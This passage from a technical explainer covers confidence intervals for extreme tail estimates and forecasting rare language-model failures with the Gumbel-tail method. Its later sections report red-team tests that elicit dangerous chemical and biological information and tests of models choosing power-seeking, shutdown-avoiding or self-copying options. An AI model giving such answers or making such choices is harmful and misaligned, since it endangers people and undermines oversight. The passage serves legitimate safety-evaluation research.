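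Data tilting, the third method, gives each of the n observations a weight. For each candidate level, it finds the weights closest to 1/n that make the weighted Weissman estimate equal the candidate. To reach a level above the original estimate, for instance, it puts more weight on the largest scores. The distance from equal weights is the sum of q_i · log(n · q_i), where q_i is the weight of observation i, and the method accepts a candidate if 2n times this distance is at most 3.84. For 100 scores with the spacing typical of a Pareto tail, the interval is roughly 10,000 to 250,000. Peng and Qi could not prove that the accepted levels always form a single interval, though their plots suggest that they do.

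### Misses on the unsafe side

For the normal interval, Peng and Qi also work out how far the coverage departs from its nominal value. Let T be the error in log x̂_p divided by γ̂ · log d/√k. If T were exactly normal, the probability that it falls below z would be Φ(z). In the notation used here, their result is

P(T ≤ z) ≈ Φ(z) + φ(z) · [(1 + 2z²)/(3√k) − √k · A(n/k)/(γ(1 − ρ)) − z/(2 log²d)]

where φ is the normal density. A two-sided interval covers the true level when T lies between −z and z, so we subtract the value at −z from the value at z. The first two corrections are the same at both points and cancel, which leaves

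coverage ≈ nominal coverage − z · φ(z)/log²d

This loss comes from ignoring the error in u. The true standard deviation of log x̂_p is γ · √((1 + log²d)/k), but the interval omits the 1. The true standard deviation is therefore larger than the one the interval uses by a factor of about 1 + 1/(2 log²d), which moves each limit inwards by z/(2 log²d) standard deviations. Each end then loses φ(z) · z/(2 log²d) of coverage, and the two losses add up to the term in the formula. Including the 1 in the standard deviation removes this loss.

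Peng and Qi warn that the coverage is not very accurate in general, because this term shrinks only at the rate 1/(log n)². The term is negligible for the developer. The corrections that cancel in a two-sided interval matter more, because they remain in a one-sided bound.

A developer worried about underestimating the level would use only the upper limit, with z = 1.645 for a nominal 95%. This limit falls below the true level when T is less than −1.645. At k = 100, the first correction raises this probability from 5% to about 7.2%, so the upper limit covers the true level about 93% of the time. With 20 exceedances, it does so about 90% of the time. The corresponding lower limit has coverage of about 97% at k = 100, more than the nominal 95%.

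The upper limit falls below the true level too often because the interval's centre and width both depend on the same Hill estimate. When the sample gives a low γ̂, the estimated level is too low and the interval is too short to make up for it.

The likelihood ratio method corrects most of this imbalance. On an exact Pareto tail with k = 100, its upper limit covers about 94.6% of the time. If we assume an exact Pareto tail, we can do slightly better by using the gamma distribution of k · γ̂/γ. Its 5th percentile at k = 100 is 84.1, so dividing the Hill estimate by 0.841 gives an exact 95% upper limit for γ, here 0.594. This raises the upper limit for the one-in-a-billion level to 218,000, from 178,000 with the normal formula. If failures begin at a score of 44,721, the upper limit for their probability is 1.4 × 10^(−8), or about 144 failures in ten billion queries.

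### What bias does to coverage

All these figures assume that A is zero. If A is negative, the second correction makes the upper limit fall below the true level more often. In the earlier mixture of two kinds of prompts, the true γ is 1 but the Hill estimate is typically 0.76. There, the nominal 95% upper limit from the normal formula lies above the true one-in-a-billion level in only about one sample in five.

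For two-sided intervals, the cancellation works only while the bias is small relative to the standard error. In the Burr example, a nominal 95% interval for the one-in-a-billion level contains the true value in a little over 90% of samples at k = 100, in about 30% at k = 300, and almost never at k = 1,000.

Intervals for the slope show the same pattern in simulations. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) reports that the ordinary Hill interval contains the true slope much less often than it should when k is moderate rather than small, or when ρ rises above −1 towards zero. The full-sample bootstrap doesn't solve the problem. In *Perturbation-based Inference for Extreme Value Index* (2025), its intervals consistently contained the true slope less than 95% of the time, and in one comparison they were consistently shorter than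 two alternatives.

*On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* also tests its wider intervals, which allow for a limited departure from a power law. For the 99% quantile, the ordinary 95% intervals generally contained the true value less than 95% of the time, while the wider ones had correct coverage for every distribution tested. But this was an easy test, because a level exceeded once in a hundred observations is usually well within the range of the sample.

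### Peng and Qi's simulations and the Danish fires

Peng and Qi compared their three methods on 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations from each of six distributions. Four were Burr distributions, including the one used as an example here, and two were Fréchet distributions, whose tails approach a power law with ρ = −1. They calculated 90% intervals for the levels exceeded with probability 0.01 and 0.001, with k from 20 to 300.

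Data tilting generally had the most accurate coverage, especially at large k, where bias affected it less than the other methods. They suggest that the automatic choice of weights may explain this. Data tilting also gave the shortest intervals in most cases in a smaller comparison of lengths at p = 0.01. They found the same with samples of 200, except that the likelihood ratio method performed worst at that size.

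They also tried an empirical-likelihood interval for quantiles that requires no assumption about the tail. It covered the true quantile 76% of the time at p = 0.01 and 60% at p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, the largest of 1,000 observations exceeds the true quantile in only 63% of samples, so no interval that stops at the largest observation can cover the quantile more often than that.

These are mild extrapolations, with a ratio d of 2 to 30 at p = 0.01 and 20 to 300 at p = 0.001, compared with 20 million for the developer. The size of d also affects how the methods compare. At d = 2, the threshold contributes more error than the slope, and a nominal 90% normal interval that ignores the threshold error covers only about 65% of the time, even on an exact Pareto tail. At d = 2 × 10^7, ignoring that error no longer matters, but log d multiplies any bias in the slope by nearly 17. Data tilting's lower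 sensitivity to bias would be valuable there, but the simulations do not show whether that advantage persists at such a large d.

Peng and Qi's real example uses 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than one million kroner, from 1980 to 1990. Earlier analyses had put α between 1 and 2. They calculated 90% intervals for the loss that one such fire in a thousand exceeds, with k from 60 to 400, and data tilting again gave the shortest intervals in most cases. About two of the 2,156 losses should exceed that level, so the extrapolation barely goes beyond the sample. With k = 200 and α = 1.5, d is about 93 and the normal interval extends only a factor of 1.4 either side of the estimate. Short intervals are also weak evidence for data tilting here, because nobody can check the coverage without knowing the true level.

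### How close the estimates come

In the simulations that tested their bootstrap choice of k, Danielsson and de Vries also estimated levels at the edge of each sample of 5,000 and slightly beyond it. Here are some of their results for the level that one observation in 15,000 exceeds:

| Distribution | True level | Average estimate | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
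| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 14.5 | 16.0 | 23% |
| Fréchet, α = 1 | 15,000 | 17,560 | 39% |
| Fréchet, α = 4 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 10% |
| Stable, α = 1.4 | 336 | 283 | 32% |

The largest observation in the sample is the obvious alternative to the tail estimate for a one-in-5,000 level. For Student's t with four degrees of freedom, the true level is 10.9. The largest observation averaged 13.7, with a standard deviation of 37% of the average, and the tail estimate averaged 11.5, with a standard deviation of 18%. For the Fréchet distribution with α = 1, the largest observation averaged about four times the true level, while the tail estimate was about 11% too high.

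Danielsson and de Vries also compared the tail estimate with a fully specified but incorrect model. They fitted GARCH, a standard finance model of changing volatility, to data they had generated from a different process with clusters of high volatility. The true one-in-5,000 loss was 17.6. The tail estimates averaged 17.5 with a standard deviation of 4.2, and the GARCH estimates averaged 19.1 with a standard deviation of 18.6.

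For tail probabilities they give a large-sample theorem but no simulation. Their closest test uses real share prices. They formed 500 random portfolios from seven American stocks, and on each of 1,000 days predicted the loss that the next day should exceed with a given probability, using 1,500 past returns. The table compares the average number of days on which the loss was larger than predicted:

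| Daily probability | Expected days | Tail estimate | Past returns alone | RiskMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 4.9 |
| 0.005% | 0.05 | 0.06 | none available | 1.6 |

J. P. Morgan's RiskMetrics method assumes normally distributed shocks, and its predictions for the rarest losses failed about 30 times too often. The tail estimate and the simple quantile of past returns performed about equally well where both were available, so the tail model's main benefit in this test was that it could also estimate more extreme quantiles.

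The agreement at 0.005% is weaker evidence than it looks. An average of 0.06 exceedances per portfolio is about 30 across all 500 portfolios, but every portfolio held some mixture of the same seven stocks over the same 1,000 days, so a few bad days could account for all 30.

### Dependent data and light tails

Share prices also violate the assumption that observations are independent. Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024), in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, examine 15,605 daily returns on the S&P 500 share index and estimate that extreme losses come in clusters of about five. They explain that the Weissman estimator remains valid under weak dependence, but that its variance can be larger and that correcting its bias increases the variance further.

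Keeping only extreme days that are some distance apart often removes the dependence in climate records, but it failed here even when the required gap was more than twenty trading days.

Intervals based on Hill's estimator are also less reliable when the tail is light. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026) tests 90% intervals for the effect of a treatment on very high quantiles. Those based on Hill's estimator had stable coverage for heavy-tailed data, but their coverage fell well below 90% in two of three light-tailed designs.

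### A level for future queries

A developer may want a level that new answers exceed once in a billion queries on average, over both the random sample and the future answers. The Weissman estimate does not achieve this even when the tail is exactly Pareto. Johnston (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails*, derives the average probability of exceeding an estimated level for exponential data, and then transfers the result to Pareto tails by taking logarithms. For the Weissman estimate, with the error in u ignored, it is

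(k/n) · (1 + log d/k)^(−k)

With k = 100 this is 3.6 in a billion, so ten billion queries would produce about 36 exceedances instead of 10. With k = 20 the figure would be about 49 in a billion.

The estimated level is exceeded too often even though, as shown earlier, it is 45% too high on average. This happens because a level ten times too low adds far more exceedances than a level ten times too high can remove. Johnston proves that, for tails that fall in the usual way, even an unbiased estimator of the level is exceeded too often.

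The remedy is to average the predicted tail over the plausible values of α, instead of using one estimate. Johnston does this with the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior for cases without outside information. The resulting level is

u · exp(k · γ̂ · (d^(1/k) − 1))

In the example this is about 94,500, roughly twice the Weissman estimate. If the tail is exactly Pareto and the threshold is fixed, new scores exceed a value calculated this way with the intended average probability, whatever the true α.

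Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, pursue the same aim with the generalized Pareto distribution, which does not require a heavy tail. Their bound is the upper limit of a confidence interval for a high quantile. If the interval has confidence level 1 − a and a new observation exceeds the true quantile with probability b, the observation exceeds the upper limit with probability at most about a + b. To keep this probability to about one in 100,000, they set both a and b to about one in 200,000.

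They compared three ways of calculating the upper limit, on samples of 1,000 to 10,000 and targets from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The delta method assumes an interval symmetric around the estimate, which they consider unrealistic for large quantiles. The delta method and the bootstrap both fell slightly short of the target for the rarest events in the heavy-tailed tests. The profile likelihood, which works like Peng and Qi's likelihood ratio method, was the most cautious and met the target in almost every case. The estimated quantile without a confidence limit often fell short when the sample was small.

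Pasche and colleagues therefore recommend the profile likelihood, with the bootstrap as a fallback when the profile likelihood calculation fails. With 1,000 observations, 50 of them above the threshold, and a target of one in 100,000, the calculation failed in up to 85% of runs, but it never failed with 10,000 observations.

For a risk of one in a billion, their way of dividing the risk would be extremely cautious. The developer would need an upper limit with a confidence of 1 − 5 × 10^(−10) for the level exceeded once in two billion queries. Even if the tail were exactly Pareto and the developer used the exact gamma distribution, that limit would be about 360 million, compared with 94,500 from Johnston's formula. The developer would need the larger figure only to guard against an extraordinarily unlucky sample, and at that level of caution the assumption of a Pareto tail is a much greater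 worry.

### Deliberately lowering the estimate of α

Overestimating α makes extreme events look too rare, so Gösgens and colleagues multiply the Hill estimate of α by 1 − θ, where θ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. The result still exceeds the true α only if the Hill estimate is more than 1/(1 − θ) times the true value. The probability of this falls roughly as exp(−k · f(θ)), with f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ) as before.

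However, the stated failure probability rises by a factor of d^θ. This table gives both for the running example, with k = 100. The bounds and the exact probabilities assume an exact Pareto tail.

| Margin θ | Bound on the chance of overestimating α | Exact chance | Stated probability higher by a factor of | Stated failures in ten billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 5.4 | 54 |
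| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 29 | 290 |
| 0.3 | 0.0035 | 0.0004 | 155 | 1,550 |

At θ = 0.3 the developer would use α = 1.4 instead of 2 and report a failure probability of 1.55 × 10^(−7). The same margin would have a much smaller effect close to the data. It raises the stated probability of a one-in-5,000 event, where d is 100, by a factor of four.

This method and the likelihood ratio interval measure the evidence against a given α in the same way, because setting r = 1 − θ in r − 1 − log r gives exactly f(θ). They differ in how they turn that evidence into a probability. To guarantee a chance of at most 5% from the exponential bound, θ must be about 0.225, which raises the stated failure probability 44-fold. The exact gamma distribution requires only 0.159, which raises it 14-fold. The gamma figure is the better choice for a developer willing to assume an exact Pareto tail.

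More data allow a smaller margin. With 900 exceedances from 45,000 prompts, a margin of about 0.08 brings the exponential bound down to 5% and raises the stated probability only 3.8-fold.

Gösgens and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no *scale-invariant* estimator that uses only the k largest observations can do better than the rescaled Hill estimator. Scale-invariant means that multiplying every score by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged. If such an estimator stays above (1 − θ) · α with a probability that does not vanish, then for at least one regularly varying tail, its chance of overestimating α falls at an exponential rate no faster than k · f(θ). The rescaled Hill estimator achieves that rate. A rescaled version of Pickands' estimator that uses the same number of observations does strictly worse at the same margin.

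Better rates are possible outside this class but are of little practical use. Gösgens and colleagues give the example of log(n/k) divided by the logarithm of the kth largest observation, multiplied by its own margin. This estimator can have a smaller bias than the rescaled Hill estimator, and its chance of overestimating α can fall much faster. But the estimate depends on the units. With a threshold of 10, the developer would get about 1.7 before applying the margin. Multiplying every score by ten would change that to about 0.85, although the tail's true α would stay the same.

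Gösgens and colleagues describe a similar correction from Blanchet and co-authors (2020), who look for the heaviest tail among all distributions within a chosen distance of a reference distribution. For one family of distances, the worst-case α is the reference α multiplied by (η − 1)/η, where η > 1 defines the distance. An η of 3.3 corresponds to a margin of 0.3. For the widely used Kullback-Leibler distance, the worst-case tail is heavier than any power law.

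With a fixed margin θ, the estimate converges to (1 − θ) · α rather than α, however much data the developer collects. This is unavoidable, since the theorem implies that a scale-invariant estimator cannot both converge to α and have a probability of overestimating it that falls exponentially in k. If the margin instead shrinks as k grows, that probability falls roughly like exp(−k · θ²/2). For tails with ρ < 0, the proof then requires θ to be much larger than both 1/√k and |A(n/k)|, so that the margin exceeds both the sampling error and the bias.

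The developer knows 1/√k but not A. In the mixture of two kinds of prompts, the Hill estimate of α is typically 32% too high at k = 100, and a margin of 0.24 is needed just to offset that. With θ = 0.3 the developer would still overestimate α in about a quarter of samples, whereas the exact Pareto calculation gives 0.04%.

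## Forecasting rare language-model failures from a small set of prompts

In the running example, every answer has a score that rises as the answer comes closer to failure. Many failures are binary, such as an answer containing dangerous instructions, and have no such score. Jones and colleagues therefore score the prompt instead of the answer, using the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that a sampled answer to that prompt shows the behavior in question.

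Prompts that look equally safe in an ordinary test can have very different elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

### From elicitation probabilities to a straight line

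The forecast uses n evaluation prompts to predict what will happen over N deployment queries from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues call it the *Gumbel-tail method*, and it has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each prompt.
2. Convert it to an *elicitation score*, −log(−log q). This is about −3.3 when q is one in a trillion, 0.4 when q is 50% and 4.6 when q is 99%, and it has no upper limit.
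3. Keep the ten highest scores, and give the ith highest an estimated survival probability of i/(n + 1).
4. Fit the line log S = a · score + b to these ten points by ordinary least squares, with log S as the dependent variable.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/N, where the score is −(log N + b)/a, and convert that score back to an elicitation probability.

The text of the paper does not specify the i/(n + 1) in step 3. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred it from one of the paper's figures. (The paper also prints the formula in step 5 with log N − b, which appears to be a sign error.)

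Suppose the developer measures the elicitation probabilities of the 5,000 prompts. The fitted line puts the level that one prompt in 500 exceeds at one in a trillion, and the level that one in 5,000 exceeds at one in 100 million. The exponent has shrunk from 12 to 8, or by a third. On a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold step:

| Share of prompts above the level | Elicitation probability |
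|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 215,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in a billion | 12% |

The most dangerous of the 5,000 prompts would probably produce no failures even if the developer sampled a million answers to it. Yet the line predicts that a billion queries will include a prompt that fails about one time in eight.

### Three forecasts from one line

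Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The first is the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among the N deployment queries. They forecast it as the level that one prompt in N exceeds, which is 12% for a billion queries in the example. Because the actual maximum is random, even a perfect estimate of that level would exceed the maximum about 37% of the time.

The *behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen limit. The point where the line reaches that limit gives the forecast. In the example, about 1.6 prompts in a trillion would fail more than half the time.

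The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the N queries once. To estimate it, Jones and colleagues simulate N elicitation probabilities, using the evaluation set for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for prompts rarer than one in n, and combine them.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. In the example, the average elicitation probability over all prompts is about 5.2 in a billion. A billion queries would therefore produce about five failures on average, and the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. About 4% of the expected failures would come from prompts with elicitation probabilities above 10%. Most would come from the far more numerous prompts that elicit a failure once in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts.

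### Weissman extrapolation in other coordinates

Jones and colleagues motivate their line with the Gumbel distribution and an analogy to the scaling laws for training language models. They do not mention Weissman's estimator, but a short derivation shows that the two methods extend the same kind of tail. Define

X = 1/(−log q)

The elicitation score is then log X, and the fitted line becomes

log P(X > x) = a · log x + b

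Taking exponentials gives P(X > x) = e^b · x^a, which is a Pareto tail with α = −a and γ = −1/a.

Moving along the line from survival probability k/n to 1/N multiplies X by (kN/n)^γ, which is the Weissman factor d^γ with p = 1/N. Worst-query risk corresponds to the quantile form of the estimator, and behavior frequency corresponds to the tail-probability form.

The straight line assumes that X has a Pareto tail, which is possible because X, unlike a probability, can grow without limit. Since X is about 1/(1 − q) when q is close to 1, this means that some prompts cause a failure almost every time, and that the share of prompts with a failure probability above q shrinks roughly as a power of 1 − q. If the model had at least a 10% chance of refusing any given prompt, X could never exceed 9.5, and the straight line would eventually overstate the risk.

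Extreme value theory does not guarantee that the line is straight. Jones and colleagues point out that the maxima of many distributions approach a Gumbel distribution. The normal is one of these distributions, but its log survival function keeps curving downwards, as Schwarzer and Niekum note. If the elicitation scores were normal, X would be lognormal, and a line through the top ten scores would be too shallow at higher scores.

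### Least squares or Hill

The Gumbel-tail method estimates the slope by least squares, and its line passes through the average of the ten points instead of through the threshold. Weissman extrapolation would normally use Hill's estimator on the values of X. Hill's estimate is the average amount by which the top elicitation scores exceed the threshold score.

Each high score is the score below it plus a random gap, so neighbouring points among the ten tend to be too high or too low together. Ordinary least squares ignores this dependence between their errors. Aban and Meerschaert show that the best linear unbiased fit, which accounts for the dependence and for the unequal variances, gives exactly Hill's estimator (in the version that divides by k − 1). The ordinary least squares estimate typically has about twice the variance of Hill's estimator.

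Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, study regressions run in the same direction as the one Jones and colleagues use. The slope has a relative standard error of about √(2/k), compared with 1/√k for the Hill estimator, so least squares would need about 20 points to match Hill's precision with 10. At k = 10, the two errors are 0.45 and 0.32.

For the developer, d is 10 × 10^9/5,000, or 2 million. If we use these large-sample standard errors and ignore the error in the line's height, the 95% range for the one-in-a-billion prompt's elicitation probability runs from about 2 in a billion to 80% with least squares, and from about 3 in 100,000 to 64% with Hill. Both ranges are very wide because only ten scores determine the slope.

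The standard error that regression software reports would greatly understate this uncertainty. In simulations by Gabaix and Ibragimov with 50 observations from an exact Pareto distribution, the reported standard error averaged 0.024, but the estimates of α had a standard deviation of 0.185.

Least squares also underestimates α on average, by about 13% at k = 10 according to their approximation. This makes the forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the effect of this bias on the Gumbel-tail forecast when the scores have an exactly exponential tail and the deployment is 100 times larger than the evaluation set. The average forecast then equals the expected highest score of a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. Subtracting 1/2 from each rank before taking logarithms removes most of the bias.

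They also give the most precise unbiased forecast for exponential scores, which is the kth highest score plus a constant times the average excess of the scores above it. The exponential of this forecast is the Weissman formula with a Hill slope, adjusted to predict the average highest score. With 44 evaluation prompts, 891 deployment prompts and k = 10, the forecast's mean squared error is 5.5, compared with 10.4 for the least-squares line. The randomness of the highest deployment score, which no forecast can remove, contributes 1.6 to each error.

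### The misuse tests

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on 19 requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts intended to elicit the answer, and the researchers discarded prompts that already contained its key word. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models.

In most of these tests, the target behavior was either a specific harmful sentence or the key word of that sentence, given the words before it. The researchers could calculate the probability of either from the model's word probabilities, without sampling any answers. They could therefore measure an elicitation probability of one in a trillion, but the calculation excludes answers that give the same information in any other way.

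Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all n elicitation scores, which is equivalent to a lognormal distribution for X. The comparison is therefore between a Pareto tail fitted to ten prompts and a lognormal distribution fitted to all of them. This table gives the average absolute errors in orders of magnitude:

| Target | Evaluation prompts n | Deployment queries N | Gumbel-tail error | Lognormal error |
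|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 100 to 1,000 | not applicable | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method was more accurate for all three targets, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. The errors also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the 1.7 average, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, they report that 86% were within one order of magnitude.

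Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error for worst-query risk from about 2.0 to 1.3, while the lognormal error barely changed. With 1,000 prompts, the top ten scores lie further out in the tail, and d, which measures how far the line must be extended, is a tenth as large. The gain did not come from averaging over more scores, since the slope was still estimated from ten.

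The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the lognormal method in 72%. Overestimating the risk is safer, and the upward bias of least squares probably accounts for some of the Gumbel-tail method's overestimates. But an analyst should not treat that bias as a safety margin, since nobody chose its size to suit the risk.

For behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues made forecasts only when fewer than one prompt in n exceeded the limit. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each request and averaged the forecasts across these sets on the log scale. Averaging halved the Gumbel-tail error, from 0.8 to 0.38, but reduced the lognormal error only slightly, to 3.45. Much of the Gumbel-tail error therefore came from random variation between evaluation sets, while most of the lognormal error was bias. A developer with a single evaluation set can't average in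 this way and should expect a Gumbel-tail error of 0.8, a factor of about six.

### Sampled answers and misaligned actions

In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues counted any sampled answer that contained the key word as a failure. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 prompts, and sampled 100 answers to each prompt, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure. A prompt with no failures has an estimated q of zero and no finite score, so the method needs at least ten prompts with a failure to fit its usual line.

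The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk had an average absolute log error of 0.172, a factor of about 1.5, according to the paper's main text; an appendix gives the error as 0.12. Forecasts that simply used the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set had a log error of 0.47. When the evaluation maximum was below 50% but the deployment maximum was above it, the Gumbel-tail forecast correctly exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time.

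These errors are much smaller than those in the first tests, partly because the probabilities were higher. A forecast of 30% can be too low by a factor of at most 3.3, while a forecast of one in a trillion can be too low by a factor of up to a trillion.

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling. Angell and colleagues later used it to estimate elicitation probabilities. They sampled from a version of the model altered to give more harmful answers, then reweighted the results. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own estimates of rare-event probabilities as inputs to the Gumbel-tail forecast.

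The tests of misaligned actions involved ordinary users instead of attackers. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model to set it up for a particular job. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

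Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk differed from the actual probability by 0.05 on average, and lognormal forecasts by 0.12. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, which is when a forecast is most needed. The two methods performed about equally well when Jones and colleagues averaged probabilities over random sets of ten questions or used similar summaries.

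The Gumbel-tail method was much better at forecasting how often a system prompt would make the misaligned option the more likely one, with an average error of 1.05 orders of magnitude compared with 4.10. But the questions were synthetic, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended conversations.

They also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should generate attack prompts under a fixed budget, a cheaper one or a better one that cost 10 to 100 times more per prompt. Using the forecasts, they chose the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so at longer range, as expected from the least-squares bias.

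### How far the tests extrapolated

With ten scores in the fit, the extrapolation ratio is d = 10N/n. The tests and a deployment of a billion queries compare as follows:

| Forecast | n | N | Extrapolation ratio d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest worst-query test | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Longest sampled-answer test | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Longest worst-query test | 100 | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Longest aggregate-risk test | 1,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
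| A billion queries | 1,000 | 1 billion | 10 million |

The aggregate-risk figure overstates how much of the tail that test covered. Jones and colleagues simulated 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts, so the simulated deployments contained no prompts beyond the most extreme of those. Measured by the rarity of the prompts, d was only about 1,000. The longest worst-query tests have a different weakness, which is that each combination of request and model supplied only one forecast, because 100,000 prompts are enough for only one deployment set of 90,000.

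Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. This fairly describes the sampling error, which grows with log d. Going from d = 9,000 to 10 million less than doubles log d, from 9.1 to 16.1. But the line must also stay straight out to one-in-a-billion prompts, and none of the experiments checked whether it does. The longest worst-query test reached only one-in-90,000 prompts, which are about 11,000 times more common.

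They stopped at three orders of magnitude because measuring the ground truth for a larger deployment would require millions to billions of prompts. Other evaluations cannot easily supply those measurements. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution when behaviors are rare enough. Their own method reaches rare behaviors by searching for progressively more severe answers, but it estimates probabilities under an artificial distribution of prompts, not real traffic.

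The experiments also had no error bars and did not test forecasts when the kind of prompt changed between evaluation and deployment. For each test, one procedure generated both sets of prompts, so they came from the same distribution. Real attackers can change their prompts in response to a model's refusals, and users can find new uses for the model. Even without such a change, an evaluation set can miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum later found forecasts that were too low on real user prompts.

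## Where the language-model forecasts fail, and how to check them

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on prompts written by language models. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They took 85,601 English prompts labeled "toxic" and scored each by the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word from a fixed list. They then repeatedly drew 44 prompts at random, fitted the line, and compared its forecast with the highest score in a larger random draw.

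The forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast in the median draw. Picking the worst size for each model exaggerates the errors, and 44 prompts is a very small evaluation set. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest.

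Forecasts from larger evaluation sets can fail too. In one case, which used 250 prompts and a line through the top 50 scores, the forecast for the small model Qwen3-0.6B was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The riskiest of the 2,050 deployment prompts had a probability of 3.2%, but the forecast was about 0.05%. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this case, the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts, to illustrate a large error.

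### Three parts of the forecast error

To explain such errors, Schwarzer and Niekum subtract the highest elicitation score in deployment from the forecast score, so that a positive error means the forecast is too high. They then split the error into three parts, plus a remainder that is small for some tails but not for all:

error ≈ rank noise + curvature − effect of a missing kind of prompt

Rank noise arises because nobody knows exactly how rare each top score is. It equals the slope γ times a random number whose distribution is the same for every model. That distribution depends only on k, the ratio N/n, and the plotting positions, which are the survival probabilities the method assigns to the top scores.

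The least-squares forecast is too high on average because of the usual plotting positions. With 5,000 prompts, the method treats the highest score as a one-in-5,001 value. That is correct for the average survival probability, but the line uses the logarithm of that probability, and averaging on the log scale makes the top score a one-in-8,900 value. The tenth-highest score is a one-in-526 value on the same scale, close to the one in 500 that the method assigns. The method therefore puts a tenfold change in rarity between the tenth-highest score and the highest, when the change is typically 17-fold. This makes the fitted line rise too quickly, so the forecasts extrapolated from it are too high.

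With a line fitted to ten scores and a deployment ten times larger than the evaluation set, the average error is 0.79γ even if the tail is perfectly straight. This is the same as forecasting for a deployment 2.2 times larger than the real one. At the same ratio, the bias changes sign when the line is fitted to about 80 scores. Other plotting positions can remove the bias, but not the random variation.

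Curvature makes the straight-line forecast too high if the elicitation scores rise more and more slowly further into the tail, as normally distributed scores do. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster and faster.

A kind of prompt missing from the evaluation sample always lowers the forecast. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusually risky kind. About 61% of samples of 5,000 prompts would contain none of them, while ten billion queries would contain about a million. A line fitted to one of those samples would describe only the other prompts. If the evaluation and deployment prompts come from different distributions, the error has a fourth part, the gap between the two tails. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment, even when two standard measures of distance between the distributions are tiny.

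These parts can cancel. On a related set of 121,097 WildChat prompts, again with Qwen3-0.6B and offensive words, the average error was −2.5γ with 1,000 evaluation prompts, +0.35γ with 5,000 and +3.4γ with 25,000. Each deployment was ten times the size of the evaluation set. With 5,000 prompts, rank noise alone should have contributed +0.79γ, so the tail's shape must have offset part of that. The error with 25,000 is partly an effect of the test, because the simulated deployment drew 250,000 prompts with replacement from only 121,097 and so could contain nothing riskier than the riskiest of those.

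### Training a model to be forecastable

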